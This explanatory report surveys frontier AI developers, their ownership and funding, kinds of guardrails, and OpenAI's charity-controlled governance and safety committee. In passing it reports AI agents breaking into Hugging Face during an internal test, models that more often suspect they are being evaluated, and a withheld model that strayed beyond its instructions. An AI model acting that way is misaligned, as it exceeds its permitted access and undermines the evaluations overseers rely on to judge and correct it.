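# Who is building advanced AI, and what guardrails apply to frontier AI developers

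## The companies that build frontier AI

Frontier AI developers are the few organisations that train the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The leading American ones are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, which has belonged to Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX since February 2026. France has Mistral AI, and China has several, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. People use these companies' models to write software, read documents and do research, and increasingly let them work as agents, which pursue a task over many steps using tools such as a web browser or a command line.

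Most of these companies are young. Google bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, in 2014 and merged it with its own research group, Google Brain, in 2023. Musk, Sam Altman and others founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. Several of its senior staff left and founded Anthropic in 2021. OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public in November 2022, and a field that had been funded mostly by research budgets went on to gain hundreds of millions of users. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Mistral and DeepSeek began the same year.

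The abilities that customers pay for in these models can also be used to do harm. A model that finds security holes for a network's owner can also find them for an intruder, and a model that helps a biologist plan an experiment might help someone who wants to make a pathogen. A guardrail is any rule, technical measure or outside check that limits what a developer may train, use or release. Whether a company keeps to a guardrail that costs it money depends a good deal on who controls the company and where its money comes from.

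### Training compute

A frontier model is a general-purpose model that is among the most capable of its time. Which models qualify changes as the field advances, and a company cannot easily check in advance whether its model will. Lawmakers have therefore relied on training compute, which can be counted. It is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model.

A model consists of a very large set of numbers, its parameters (or weights), and training adjusts them as the model works through text cut into word-pieces called tokens. A common rule of thumb puts training compute at

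6 × parameters × training tokens.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations per parameter for each token. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the token passes forward through the network, and working out how the parameter should then change takes about 4 more operations.

Training a model with 400 billion parameters (4×10^11) on 40 trillion tokens (4×10^13) takes an estimated 6 × 4×10^11 × 4×10^13 = 9.6×10^25 FLOP. That is almost ten times the European Union's threshold of 10^25 and 4% below California's threshold of 10^26. Another 1.7 trillion tokens would put the model above California's threshold too. A long final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards the model for good answers, might also do so, because California counts later training along with the first run.

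The formula gives only a rough estimate. Many large models use only some of their parameters to process each token, and for those models the formula should count only the active parameters. Developers seldom publish either of the formula's inputs for their best models, so outsiders usually have to estimate both. Compute is also a fair guide to ability only among models of about the same date, because training methods improve.

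Teslarati's *Google wants more of SpaceX, reveals Elon Musk*, citing Reuters, puts Google's rental of roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX at $920 million a month. If each chip performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, about 40% of the rated speed of Nvidia's older H100, together they would finish the example run in about 25 days, for roughly $750 million in rent. Newer chips would be faster, and the estimate leaves out salaries, data, experiments and failed runs. Even so, the cost explains why so few companies develop frontier AI.

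### The developers in late 2026

The list of flagship models changes quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup compiled from the vendors' own announcements, shows that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all released new flagships within ten days that month. Anthropic was first, with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. OpenAI followed on 17 November with *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, offering Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work. Google released three Gemini 4 models between 10 and 18 November. Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November 2026* (2026) describes one of them, Gemini 4 Carbon, as the company's most powerful.

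Meta and xAI are harder to place. Meta's newest release, Muse Ember, is a small model for repetitive work, and Meta intends the larger Muse Wonder to do its planning, according to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026). xAI had not yet released Grok 4.8 on 10 November. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026) reports that Musk promised a limited rollout that week and conceded that the model would fall short of Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from September. The Mistral and DeepSeek rows below are based on what was public in 2025.

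| Developer | Flagship model | Who holds control | Main source of money | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra (17 November 2026) | The OpenAI Foundation, a charity, appoints the board | ChatGPT subscriptions, sales to businesses, investors | Closed; some smaller models open |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 (9 November 2026) | The founders, with the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Sales of Claude to businesses and subscribers, investors | Closed |
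| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Carbon (10 November 2026) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, through Alphabet | Alphabet's advertising and cloud business | Closed; the smaller Gemma models open |
| Meta | Muse Wonder | Mark Zuckerberg | Advertising | Sold as a hosted service; the earlier Llama models open |
| xAI, within SpaceX | Grok 4.8 (unreleased on 10 November 2026) | Elon Musk | SpaceX: data-centre rental, Starlink | Closed; some older Grok models open |
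| Mistral AI | Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Founders and private investors; the chip-equipment maker ASML held about 11% in 2025 | Investors, sales to businesses | Open |
| Alibaba | Qwen4-Max (16 November 2026) | The Alibaba Partnership, a group of senior managers, nominates most directors | Online retail and cloud computing | Closed; many other Qwen models open |
| DeepSeek | The V series | Its founder, Liang Wenfeng (2025) | His hedge fund, High-Flyer | Open |

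Whether a model is closed or open-weight, shown in the last column, affects how much control its developer keeps. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters on its own or its partners' servers and customers send in requests, so the developer can watch for misuse, tighten a filter or switch the model off. Anyone can download an open-weight model's parameters, run them on their own machines and alter them, including by training the model to stop refusing requests, and nobody can recall the copies. All eight models on TecAdmin's November list are closed, including Alibaba's, although the company became known abroad for its open Qwen models.

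### Founders' votes at Google, Meta and SpaceX

OpenAI and Anthropic each have an unusual legal structure, designed partly to limit commercial pressure. Google, Meta and SpaceX have a more familiar structure, in which founders keep control through shares with extra votes.

In a hypothetical company with 100 shares, the founder holds 10 shares with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 90 with one vote each. The founder then has 100 of the 190 votes, or 53%, with a tenth of the equity.

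Alphabet, Google's parent, has class A shares with one vote each, class B shares with ten and, since 2014, class C shares with none. Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold most of the class B shares and together have slightly more than half of all votes. Neither has a majority alone, so they control the company only when they vote together. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg has a majority by himself, with about 61% of the votes according to the company's 2025 proxy statement, although he owns a much smaller share of the stock.

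Musk's position at SpaceX looks stronger still. NewsBreak's *Who Owns xAI in 2026?* (2026) puts him at roughly 42% of the equity and about 82% of the votes. It cites no filing for the split, so the exact figures are uncertain. If they are roughly right, Musk could sell much of his stake and still outvote all other shareholders combined.

The board of directors has formal authority over each of these companies. Directors can dismiss a chief executive, refuse a budget, set up a safety committee or hold back a product. They owe their duties to the company and all its shareholders, including those who cannot outvote the founder. But shareholders elect the directors, and a founder with most of the votes can replace them at the next annual meeting. If Meta's board overruled Zuckerberg on the release of a model, he could replace the directors within months. Outside investors at Alphabet and Meta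 have repeatedly proposed one vote per share, but the founders' votes have defeated every proposal, so shareholders who disagree with a founder can do little except sell their shares.

Boards have more power when the founder's private interest conflicts with that of the other shareholders, because courts scrutinize such deals. For example, Financial Express' *SpaceX's AI boom pays off* (2026) reports that SpaceX and Tesla, the carmaker Musk also runs, are considering a merger, and that each has formed a special board committee to evaluate it. Musk told investors that he thought the merger was a good idea but could not join the committees' discussions because he has an interest on both sides. Shareholders would have to approve any deal. Musk could probably carry the SpaceX vote by himself, unless the terms reserve it for the other shareholders.

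A founder has lost such a fight before. In 2016 Facebook, now Meta, proposed a class of non-voting shares that would have let Zuckerberg give away most of his stock and keep control. Shareholders sued in Delaware, and the company dropped the plan in September 2017, days before the trial.

All of this protects investors, mainly from paying for things that benefit the founder. People whom an AI system might injure have no standing under it. Directors of Delaware companies, which included Alphabet and Meta in 2025, do have a duty to watch for serious breaches of law in the central parts of the business, and shareholders can sue directors who ignore the warning signs. Those suits are hard to win, and they can succeed only where a law already prohibits what the company did.

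Founder control also removes one source of pressure to hurry. A chief executive who answers to dispersed shareholders may find it hard to hold back a finished product for three months while rivals sell theirs. Zuckerberg or Musk could do so, and no activist fund could remove him for it. But founder control leaves almost no one who could object if the founder wants to hurry, so which effect matters more depends on one person's judgement.

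#### When the laboratory is a division

Google DeepMind and xAI have no outside shareholders of their own, and neither publishes full financial accounts. Their parent companies, which also sell other products, make the final decisions about the labs' models.

The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating with Google for a separate legal structure, because they thought no single corporation should control very powerful AI, and that Google had ended the talks. DeepMind has kept its name and its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, but he works for Alphabet, and DeepMind has no independent board that could refuse a release Alphabet wanted.

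xAI travelled in the same direction faster. It began as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. CNBC reported in 2025 that xAI had given up that status the year before. Then SpaceX bought it in an all-stock deal that, in NewsBreak's account, valued xAI at about $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion. It is now a wholly owned subsidiary, and its managers run it for SpaceX.

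A laboratory that is a division of a larger company can draw on its parent's advertising or satellite income in a bad year, so a weak model need not threaten its survival, as it might at a company that relies on model sales alone. It can also borrow the parent's staff. Musk credited Starlink engineers with helping to rewrite the software that trains and runs Grok, according to IBTimes UK. For outsiders, the merger mostly means less information. SpaceX reports its AI results as one segment called Super Intelligence, which Gulf News' *SpaceX revenue soars 161% in Q3* describes as covering computing infrastructure, models and software applications. The segment's total does not show how much Grok earns.

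### Suppliers, investors and rivals

Every developer in the table depends on a few suppliers. Nvidia designs most of the chips that developers use to train models. Amazon, Microsoft and Google own the largest cloud businesses, which rent computing power to developers and sell the developers' models to business customers. *Claude Fable 5.2* (2026), an entry in the software directory TrustList, lists Anthropic's model as available through all three. Mint reports that Meta's Muse models are on sale through Google Cloud and Oracle Cloud. Google therefore earns money from Claude and Muse, which compete with Google DeepMind's models.

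The same suppliers also own stakes in their customers. In October 2025 OpenAI's reorganisation left Microsoft with about 27% of the company, and OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of services from Azure, Microsoft's cloud. A month later Microsoft said it would invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Nvidia said it would invest up to $10 billion. Anthropic committed to buy $30 billion of Azure computing, which runs on Nvidia chips. By then Amazon had committed $8 billion to Anthropic and was selling it computing power. Google also held a stake in Anthropic and had agreed to supply it with up to a million of Google's AI chips.

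In such a deal, the supplier's money can come back to it. The supplier buys shares in the developer, which spends the cash, and usually a good deal more, on the supplier's chips or cloud services. The supplier books revenue, and the developer's added computing power makes it worth more to the next investor, which raises the value of the supplier's shares. Nothing about this is improper, and it has allowed data centres to be built faster than developers could have managed from their own sales. But the sellers of computing are funding some of the demand for it, and a fall in demand for AI would reduce both the supplier's sales and the value of its stake in the developer.

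SpaceX owns a frontier developer, but Khaleej Times' *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (2026) reports that its AI revenue comes mainly from renting data centres to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* (2026) reports that one customer accounted for 34.5% of SpaceX's total revenue in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5 billion. SpaceX's filing calls this customer "Customer B", and Bloomberg identified it as Anthropic, citing a person familiar with the matter.

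Business Today reports that Anthropic's commitments to SpaceX could reach $120.5 billion through 2029, with payments of about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is running in December. But Anthropic can leave on 90 days' notice after fixed periods that end in January and March 2027. Teslarati cites reports that Anthropic's executives told analysts they would not extend the deal beyond the second quarter of 2027. It also cites Musk's reply that Anthropic had said it was "extremely likely" to keep renting. Musk has also said that the 90-day clauses work both ways. If he means that SpaceX can also give notice, then Musk, who controls another frontier developer, can take away part of Anthropic's computing power.

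In principle, this gives suppliers strong influence over safety. A chip maker or cloud provider could refuse to serve a developer that had dropped its precautions, and few developers could replace the capacity quickly. But suppliers have a financial incentive not to refuse, because Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all earn more when developers train and sell more. Those that hold shares in a developer also gain as shareholders.

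### What a developer gains by moving fast

SpaceX's AI segment increased its revenue a little over ninefold in a year. It took in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Business Times' *SpaceX profit beats estimates on 161% revenue jump*, up from $813 million in the same quarter of 2025, according to Gulf News. The segment also went from an operating loss of $1.7 billion to an operating profit of $431 million.

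SpaceX's capital expenditure also rose, to $19.6 billion in the quarter from $6.9 billion a year before, and exceeded the company's total revenue of $14.58 billion. Gulf News attributes most of the rise to computing infrastructure. SpaceX's computing capacity nearly tripled in twelve months, from 0.6 to 1.7 gigawatts.

Anthropic does the same thing with leases instead of buildings. Its October filing to sell shares to the public disclosed $417 billion in future leases of computing and infrastructure, according to Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*. As the headline indicates, the company is also losing a great deal of money. A developer that owes $3.1 billion a month in rent and holds back a new model for two months must still pay the rent, without the sales that would have covered it.

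Stock market listings add pressure to release models on schedule. Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) described OpenAI in June as the third of three AI companies racing to Wall Street. SpaceX has traded on Nasdaq since that month. A public company has to explain each quarter to its investors, and a postponed flagship model is awkward to explain. On the other hand, a listing brings audited accounts and a legal duty to disclose material risks, which give outsiders more information than these companies volunteered while they were private. Anthropic's lease figure is an example.

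The leading AI companies release competing models within days or weeks of one another. Anthropic introduced Claude Opus 5.5 only 48 days before Claude Fable 5.2, which outperformed it on nearly every capability Anthropic tested. According to TrustList, Fable 5.2 ranked first of 74 models on 10 November, with a score of 65 on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a firm that runs the same tests on all the main models. Eight days after Fable 5.2's release, OpenAI claimed that GPT-6.2 Astra beat it by 5.5% on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, at a twentieth of the cost (InfoCity, *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol*, 2026). A day later, *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced a cheaper Google model that ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index.

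OpenAI made the comparison itself, and companies choose which test results they publish. Still, the ranking of the top models can evidently change within weeks, and a serious round of safety testing can take as long. A developer that adds two months of testing may launch a model that competitors have already surpassed.

Customers can act on small differences because switching is easy. A business that buys Claude through Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud can often buy a competitor's model from the same place. Prices have moved accordingly. Fable 5.2 costs $8 per million tokens of input and $40 per million of output, down from $10 and $50 for its predecessor, and OpenAI set the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra eight days later. Google charged half that for Gemini 4 Carbon after an introductory offer ended, and Alibaba charges $1.50 and $4.50 for Qwen4-Max.

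Competition also directly affects guardrails. TecAdmin lists among Fable 5.2's selling points that its safeguards block about 55% fewer legitimate requests than before, by Anthropic's own measure. Developers lose sales when their filters refuse legitimate questions from customers such as security engineers, so they have good reason to make the filters more precise. They have a similar reason to make them looser, and it can be hard for outsiders to tell which they have done.

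Moving quickly does not always benefit a developer. A bad accident could drive away its large customers or prompt the government to intervene, and a company that expects to be in business for decades has to consider that. But the developer gets the gain from an early launch within the quarter, while the loss from an accident is uncertain, would come later, and may fall mostly on other people.

### Four kinds of guardrail

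Guardrails differ chiefly in who writes the rule and in who can change it when it starts to hurt.

**The companies' own rules.** Most of the large developers publish a safety framework, which lists the dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability that call for stronger safeguards, such as misuse filters, restricted access or better protection of the model's files. Developers usually publish a system card with each major model, describing its abilities, tests and safeguards. OpenAI rated both GPT-6.2 models "critical" for cybersecurity and "high" for biology and chemistry, InfoCity reports, and Astra became its first public model to be rated "high" for AI self-improvement, the ability to speed up the development of new AI. OpenAI responded with wider monitoring and stricter filters. Anthropic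 sells one underlying model in two versions. Fable 5.2, which has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, is available to everyone, and Mythos 5.2, which lacks them, is available to organisations that pass verification.

Rules that an AI company writes for itself can be detailed and quick to adapt, since the people who write them know the model best. But the company also judges its own test results and can change the rules whenever it likes.

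**Voluntary commitments to others.** These are promises a developer makes to a government or to its competitors. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, promised to publish safety frameworks and to set thresholds beyond which they would not develop or deploy a model. The White House Accord of September 2026 is another such commitment. A joint promise can ease each company's fear of being the only one to slow down, which a company's own policy cannot do. A developer that breaks such a promise generally suffers only embarrassment.

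**Outside evaluation.** An outside evaluator is a body other than the developer that tests a model or checks whether the developer's controls work. METR, an American non-profit, is among the best known. According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Launches New Claude Fable and Mythos 5.2 Models* (2026), Fable 5.2 was Anthropic's first release since a METR report on the company. That report examined internal deployment, a developer's use of its models inside the company, which customers and most regulators never see. According to Denar.mk's *Anthropic шокираше*, METR found that AI models roughly double the pace of Anthropic's AI progress, though much is still uncertain.

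Evaluators can contradict a company in public, which is very valuable, but they see only what the developer lets them see and cannot forbid anything. Tests are also getting harder to trust, whoever runs them. Anthropic reported that, compared with its other recent models, its two new ones more often voice suspicion that they are being evaluated, which makes it harder to judge how they will behave in ordinary use.

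**Law.** Laws bind developers whether or not they agree to them, and regulators or courts can penalize violations. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union all have laws aimed at frontier developers, and China has its own rules for AI services. But legislatures are slow, and a fixed threshold such as 10^26 FLOP doesn't adjust as training methods improve. Governments can also act by order, without waiting for a new statute. Gangwar (2026) notes in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics* that earlier versions of Fable and Mythos went off the market on government directives. Anthropic's founders and directors could not have kept them on sale by a vote.

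## How a charity controls OpenAI

A charity called the OpenAI Foundation appoints OpenAI's directors, although it owns only about a quarter of the company. The attorneys general of Delaware and California accepted this arrangement in October 2025 on written conditions. One condition lets a committee of the charity's board stop OpenAI from releasing a model.

### From research charity to public benefit corporation

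OpenAI began in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit with a mission to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. It defines AGI roughly as AI that outperforms people at most paid work. Donations could not pay for the computing, so in 2019 OpenAI created a subsidiary that outsiders could invest in, with a cap on their returns. The earliest investors could make at most 100 times their money, and any profit above that would go to the nonprofit. Microsoft has invested $13 billion since 2019, according to Verdict's *OpenAI submits confidential IPO filing, timing and terms undecided* (2026).

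The nonprofit's board also governed the subsidiary. On 17 November 2023, the board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs, and investors pressed for his return. Altman returned four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not concerns about AI safety, though the details are still disputed.

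The directors had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they lost because they could not run the company without its staff. An order to hold back one model should be easier to enforce, since few engineers would resign over a delay of a few weeks. But after what happened in 2023, directors may hesitate to give even that order.

In 2024 OpenAI planned a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened a review that October. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) credits Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, with prompting the change. The revised restructuring, completed on 28 October 2025, removed the caps on returns and turned the subsidiary into a public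 benefit corporation with ordinary shares.

### Control without a majority stake

The Foundation's common stock, about 26% of the company, gives it a share of the company's value. Its control comes from a separate class of stock, Class N, which carries the right to appoint and remove the company's directors. Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025) puts Microsoft's stake after the restructuring at about 27%. That stake was slightly larger than the Foundation's but carried no right to appoint or remove directors. Employees and other investors held the rest.

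These percentages may have fallen since. OpenAI raised $122 billion in March 2026, as Eadicicco and Duffy (2026) report in *OpenAI files for IPO*. New shares normally shrink every existing holder's percentage, although Stokel-Walker still put the Foundation's stake at 26% that November. Dilution does not weaken the Foundation's control. If OpenAI issued new shares equal to a tenth of the enlarged company, a 26% stake would shrink to 23.4%, but the Foundation would still appoint every director. It could sell its whole stake and keep control, as Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*.

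Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), an agreement with OpenAI dated 27 October, the company needs the Foundation's written approval to change its mission, sell material assets, create more Class N stock or, with some exceptions, issue shares that can vote for directors. OpenAI's managers therefore cannot dilute the charity's control without its consent.

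The Foundation could still give up that control, because the memorandum allows its board to relinquish the Class N stock. Its power to remove directors is also weaker than its power to appoint them. The memorandum calls only the power to appoint "sole", and Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring, describes the power to remove as non-exclusive. Other shareholders may therefore be able to remove a director the Foundation wants to keep, though the Foundation would choose the successor.

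| Decision | Who makes it under the memorandum | Notice to California's attorney general |
|---|---|---|
| Appoint a company director | The Foundation's board alone | None required |
| Remove a company director | The Foundation's board, perhaps not exclusively | None required |
| Halt a release on safety grounds | The Safety and Security Committee | None required |
| Change the company's mission | The company, with the Foundation's approval | 21 days |
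| Transfer control of the company | The Foundation must consent | 21 days |
| Materially change the committee's authority | The Foundation | In advance, with no fixed period |

### What the directors may weigh

OpenAI's directors have the usual balancing duty of directors of a public benefit corporation on most questions, but on safety and security the company's charter lets them consider only the mission.

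Suppose six more weeks of testing would cost OpenAI $2 billion in sales. Directors of an ordinary public benefit corporation could count that loss against the delay, but OpenAI's directors would have to ignore the loss to shareholders and ask whether waiting served the mission better than releasing. The rule also protects them if a shareholder sues over the lost profit, because they would have been following the charter.

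The rule applies only once someone has classed a decision as a safety decision, and Bracy notes that the company's articles do not define safety. Directors may disagree about whether a launch date is a commercial matter or a safety matter. Following the mission does not always mean being cautious, either. A director could sincerely believe that humanity benefits from having a powerful model sooner, or that OpenAI needs the revenue to stay ahead of less careful companies.

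### The Safety and Security Committee

The committee belongs to the Foundation's board, not the company's. When OpenAI gave the committee its current role in 2024, The Decoder named four members: Zico Kolter, the committee's chair and head of the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University; Adam D'Angelo, chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired general; and Nicole Seligman, Sony's former general counsel. The committee still had four members in November 2025, according to an Associated Press interview with Kolter carried by Fortune (2025).

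Under the memorandum, the committee reviews how OpenAI handles safety and security in developing and deploying models. It can order changes or halt a release, even when a model falls within the company's own risk thresholds. Under OpenAI's safety framework, the chief executive or someone he designates ordinarily decides whether to release a model, so the committee's power is a check on him. The committee does not have to show that anyone broke a rule, and it could block a model that had passed every test if it did not trust the tests.

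Kolter can attend every meeting of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives everything the directors receive, including any additional safety material.

The committee's authority over unreleased models is less clear. The memorandum mentions halting releases, but not stopping a training run or the use of a model inside the company. Yet the agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during an internal test. Under the memorandum, the committee also has "an effective approval right" over the company's safety-related actions, which might cover training and internal use. A separate contract between the Foundation and the company sets out that right. OpenAI must give the contract to the attorney general, but the memorandum does not require OpenAI to publish it.

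### What the attorneys general can enforce

The attorneys general can hold OpenAI to its promises, but neither gained the power to stop a model. California's memorandum sends disputes to the Superior Court in San Francisco and ends only if both sides agree in writing. If the Foundation abolished the committee, Bonta could ask a judge to order it restored. The memorandum sets no fines, but Bonta kept all his other rights, including those under the state's charity law. He agreed not to object on the condition that OpenAI's information was accurate and complete.

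The 21 days' notice gives his office time to go to court before a change takes effect, but not the power to veto it. The office can hire experts to examine the change and bill the Foundation. It can also meet the company's senior managers every quarter and members of the Foundation's board twice a year.

Delaware obtained largely the same commitments, along with advance notice of significant governance changes. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a charity's beneficiaries. The Delaware Department of Justice describes OpenAI's beneficiaries as "all of humanity". Ordinary people generally cannot sue on their own, so enforcement depends heavily on two elected officials.

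In the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025), Bonta said the concessions ensured that "safety will be prioritized". A court could easily tell whether OpenAI had kept its formal promises, such as appointing a director by a deadline. Deciding that the committee should have halted a particular model would be much harder, because the memorandum gives the committee the power to halt a model but sets no conditions under which it must do so.

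### Nine directors with two seats

The *OpenAI Report Card* (2026), an advocacy document that critics published a year after the deal, reports that by October 2026 nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the company's board. The other two are Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined on 9 September 2026. Both attend the company's board meetings without a vote.

Both attorneys general had given the nonprofit a year to have a second director who did not sit on the company's board, and Christiano was appointed about six weeks before the deadline. California's text, unlike Delaware's, requires a "current" director of the nonprofit, which could mean someone already serving in October 2025. Even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that Christiano satisfied the condition. It concludes that OpenAI met the minimum requirements for nonprofit control "but not the intent".

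The vote count supports the critics' case, because the full Foundation board has eleven members and needs six votes to overrule the company. Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to join them, and those four would be reversing a policy they oversee as company directors. The memorandum's remedy is yearly training on the duties of each seat.

The overlap matters less for the committee, which can act without the full board, though D'Angelo, one of its original members, sits on both boards. The overlap also has some practical use, since charity directors who sit in the company's meetings know what the company is doing. But the Foundation also has a financial interest. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, its 26% stake is worth about $325 billion, so even a director who cared only about the charity would have a reason to want the company to grow.

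The *Report Card* also says that OpenAI dropped "safety" from its mission statement and dissolved four safety teams in about two years. The change to the mission statement matters less legally than it seems to, because the memorandum preserves the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, whatever wording OpenAI uses elsewhere. The loss of the teams could matter more, because a small committee of part-time directors depends on other people's testing. The *Report Card* says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff the committee properly, but no clause directly requires this. The memorandum does require the company to lend the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge, and the Foundation's board decides if the two disagree.

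Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she doubted how far that protection would go in practice. With so many directors on both boards, she said, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She added that outsiders can hardly judge how well OpenAI is governed because it has to publish so little.

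Before the final terms were set, OpenAI (2025) answered an earlier petition from its critics in a letter to Bonta that May. It wrote that it was complying with its legal obligations and would continue to, and that many of the petition's legal arguments "collapse under a fair account of the facts". The final terms are a better answer than the letter because they gave the attorneys general commitments they can enforce in court.

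### No recorded halt

There is no public record of the Safety and Security Committee using its power to halt a release. The most likely occasion was in September 2026, when OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within the scope of its instructions, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. *OpenAI delays new AI model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) also attributes the decision to the company, and neither report mentions the committee.

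The committee may have acted privately. In 2025, Kolter declined to tell the Associated Press whether the committee had ever halted a release, saying its proceedings were confidential. The committee may also influence releases without intervening, if managers delay a model because they expect it to object. The public cannot tell from this evidence whether the committee is effective or passive. The memorandum requires yearly public reports on the company's progress toward its mission, but it does not require them to list the committee's decisions.

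When the deal was announced, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. Altman's dismissal in 2023, which lasted four days, is the closest thing to a counterexample.

### Musk v. Altman

Elon Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, sued the company, Altman and Microsoft in 2024. He argued that OpenAI had broken a charitable trust by turning a donor-funded nonprofit into a commercial business. *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026) puts the claim at $150 billion.

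The case revealed details of the directors' private investments. According to the *OpenAI Report Card*, Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and D'Angelo all held shares in the chip maker Cerebras when OpenAI signed a $20 billion contract with it, about two months after the memorandum. Altman also had a stake of about $1.7 billion in Helion, a fusion company that was negotiating to sell power to OpenAI. In all, he held more than $2 billion in about nine companies that did business with OpenAI. Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, runs Sierra, a software company that partners with OpenAI.

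The *Report Card* calls this a pattern of self-dealing. The holdings create conflicts of interest, but they do not show that OpenAI overpaid or that anyone with a stake made the decision. A company can handle these conflicts by letting only directors with no stake in the deal vote on it. The memorandum requires a conflict-of-interest policy and an independent majority on the company's board, but the board decides which of its members count as independent. The House Oversight Committee has opened an investigation, and ten state attorneys general have asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share sales, to examine Altman's dealings.

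Musk lost because a nine-member advisory jury unanimously found on 18 May 2026 that he had brought his claims too late, as Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains. Under the verdict form, jurors who reached that conclusion had to skip the remaining questions, so they never decided whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding two days later. The result spared OpenAI a possible leadership upheaval, but it was not an endorsement of the restructuring.

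Musk's lawyer said he would appeal. Musk asked the court for a separate final judgment on the charity claims, which would have let him appeal immediately, but according to Mondaq, as of August 2026 the judge had not granted one and Musk had not filed an appeal. Other parts of the case continue. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of restricting competition, and OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and business interference. The judge has expressed doubts about the antitrust claims because AI companies compete fiercely, and has appointed a mediator.

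### The share listing

OpenAI filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June 2026, three weeks after the verdict, and said the listing might take a while. On 4 November Brockman said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026) reports that by 1 December the target was the first half of 2027. OpenAI had also cut a private fundraising from $30 billion to at most $20 billion, and its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had expected.

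OpenAI's sales had also stalled. Annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier and nearly 20% below the internal forecast, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026). People familiar with the matter largely blamed the weak reception of GPT-6.2. OpenAI has also committed to about $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade, though it had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If the committee halted a flagship model in the months before the listing, the share price could be affected, and the directors would have to disregard that.

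Bracy and her co-author Orson Aguilar belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups. They argue that no charity of this kind has ever taken a company it controls public. They want the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI discloses what the arrangement could cost investors. Unless the Foundation gives up its Class N stock or agrees to change the terms, investors will own part of a company whose directors are appointed by a charity and are not allowed to consider shareholders' profits when deciding safety questions.

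## How founders and a trust share control of Anthropic

Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, but public investors have little power over the company. Its seven founders cast 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body designed for five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic, elects most of the directors and is supposed to hold the company to its public purpose. In a board dispute over a risky model, the trust would need the support of one director it cannot appoint alone to outvote the founders. The founders could then try to dissolve the trust.

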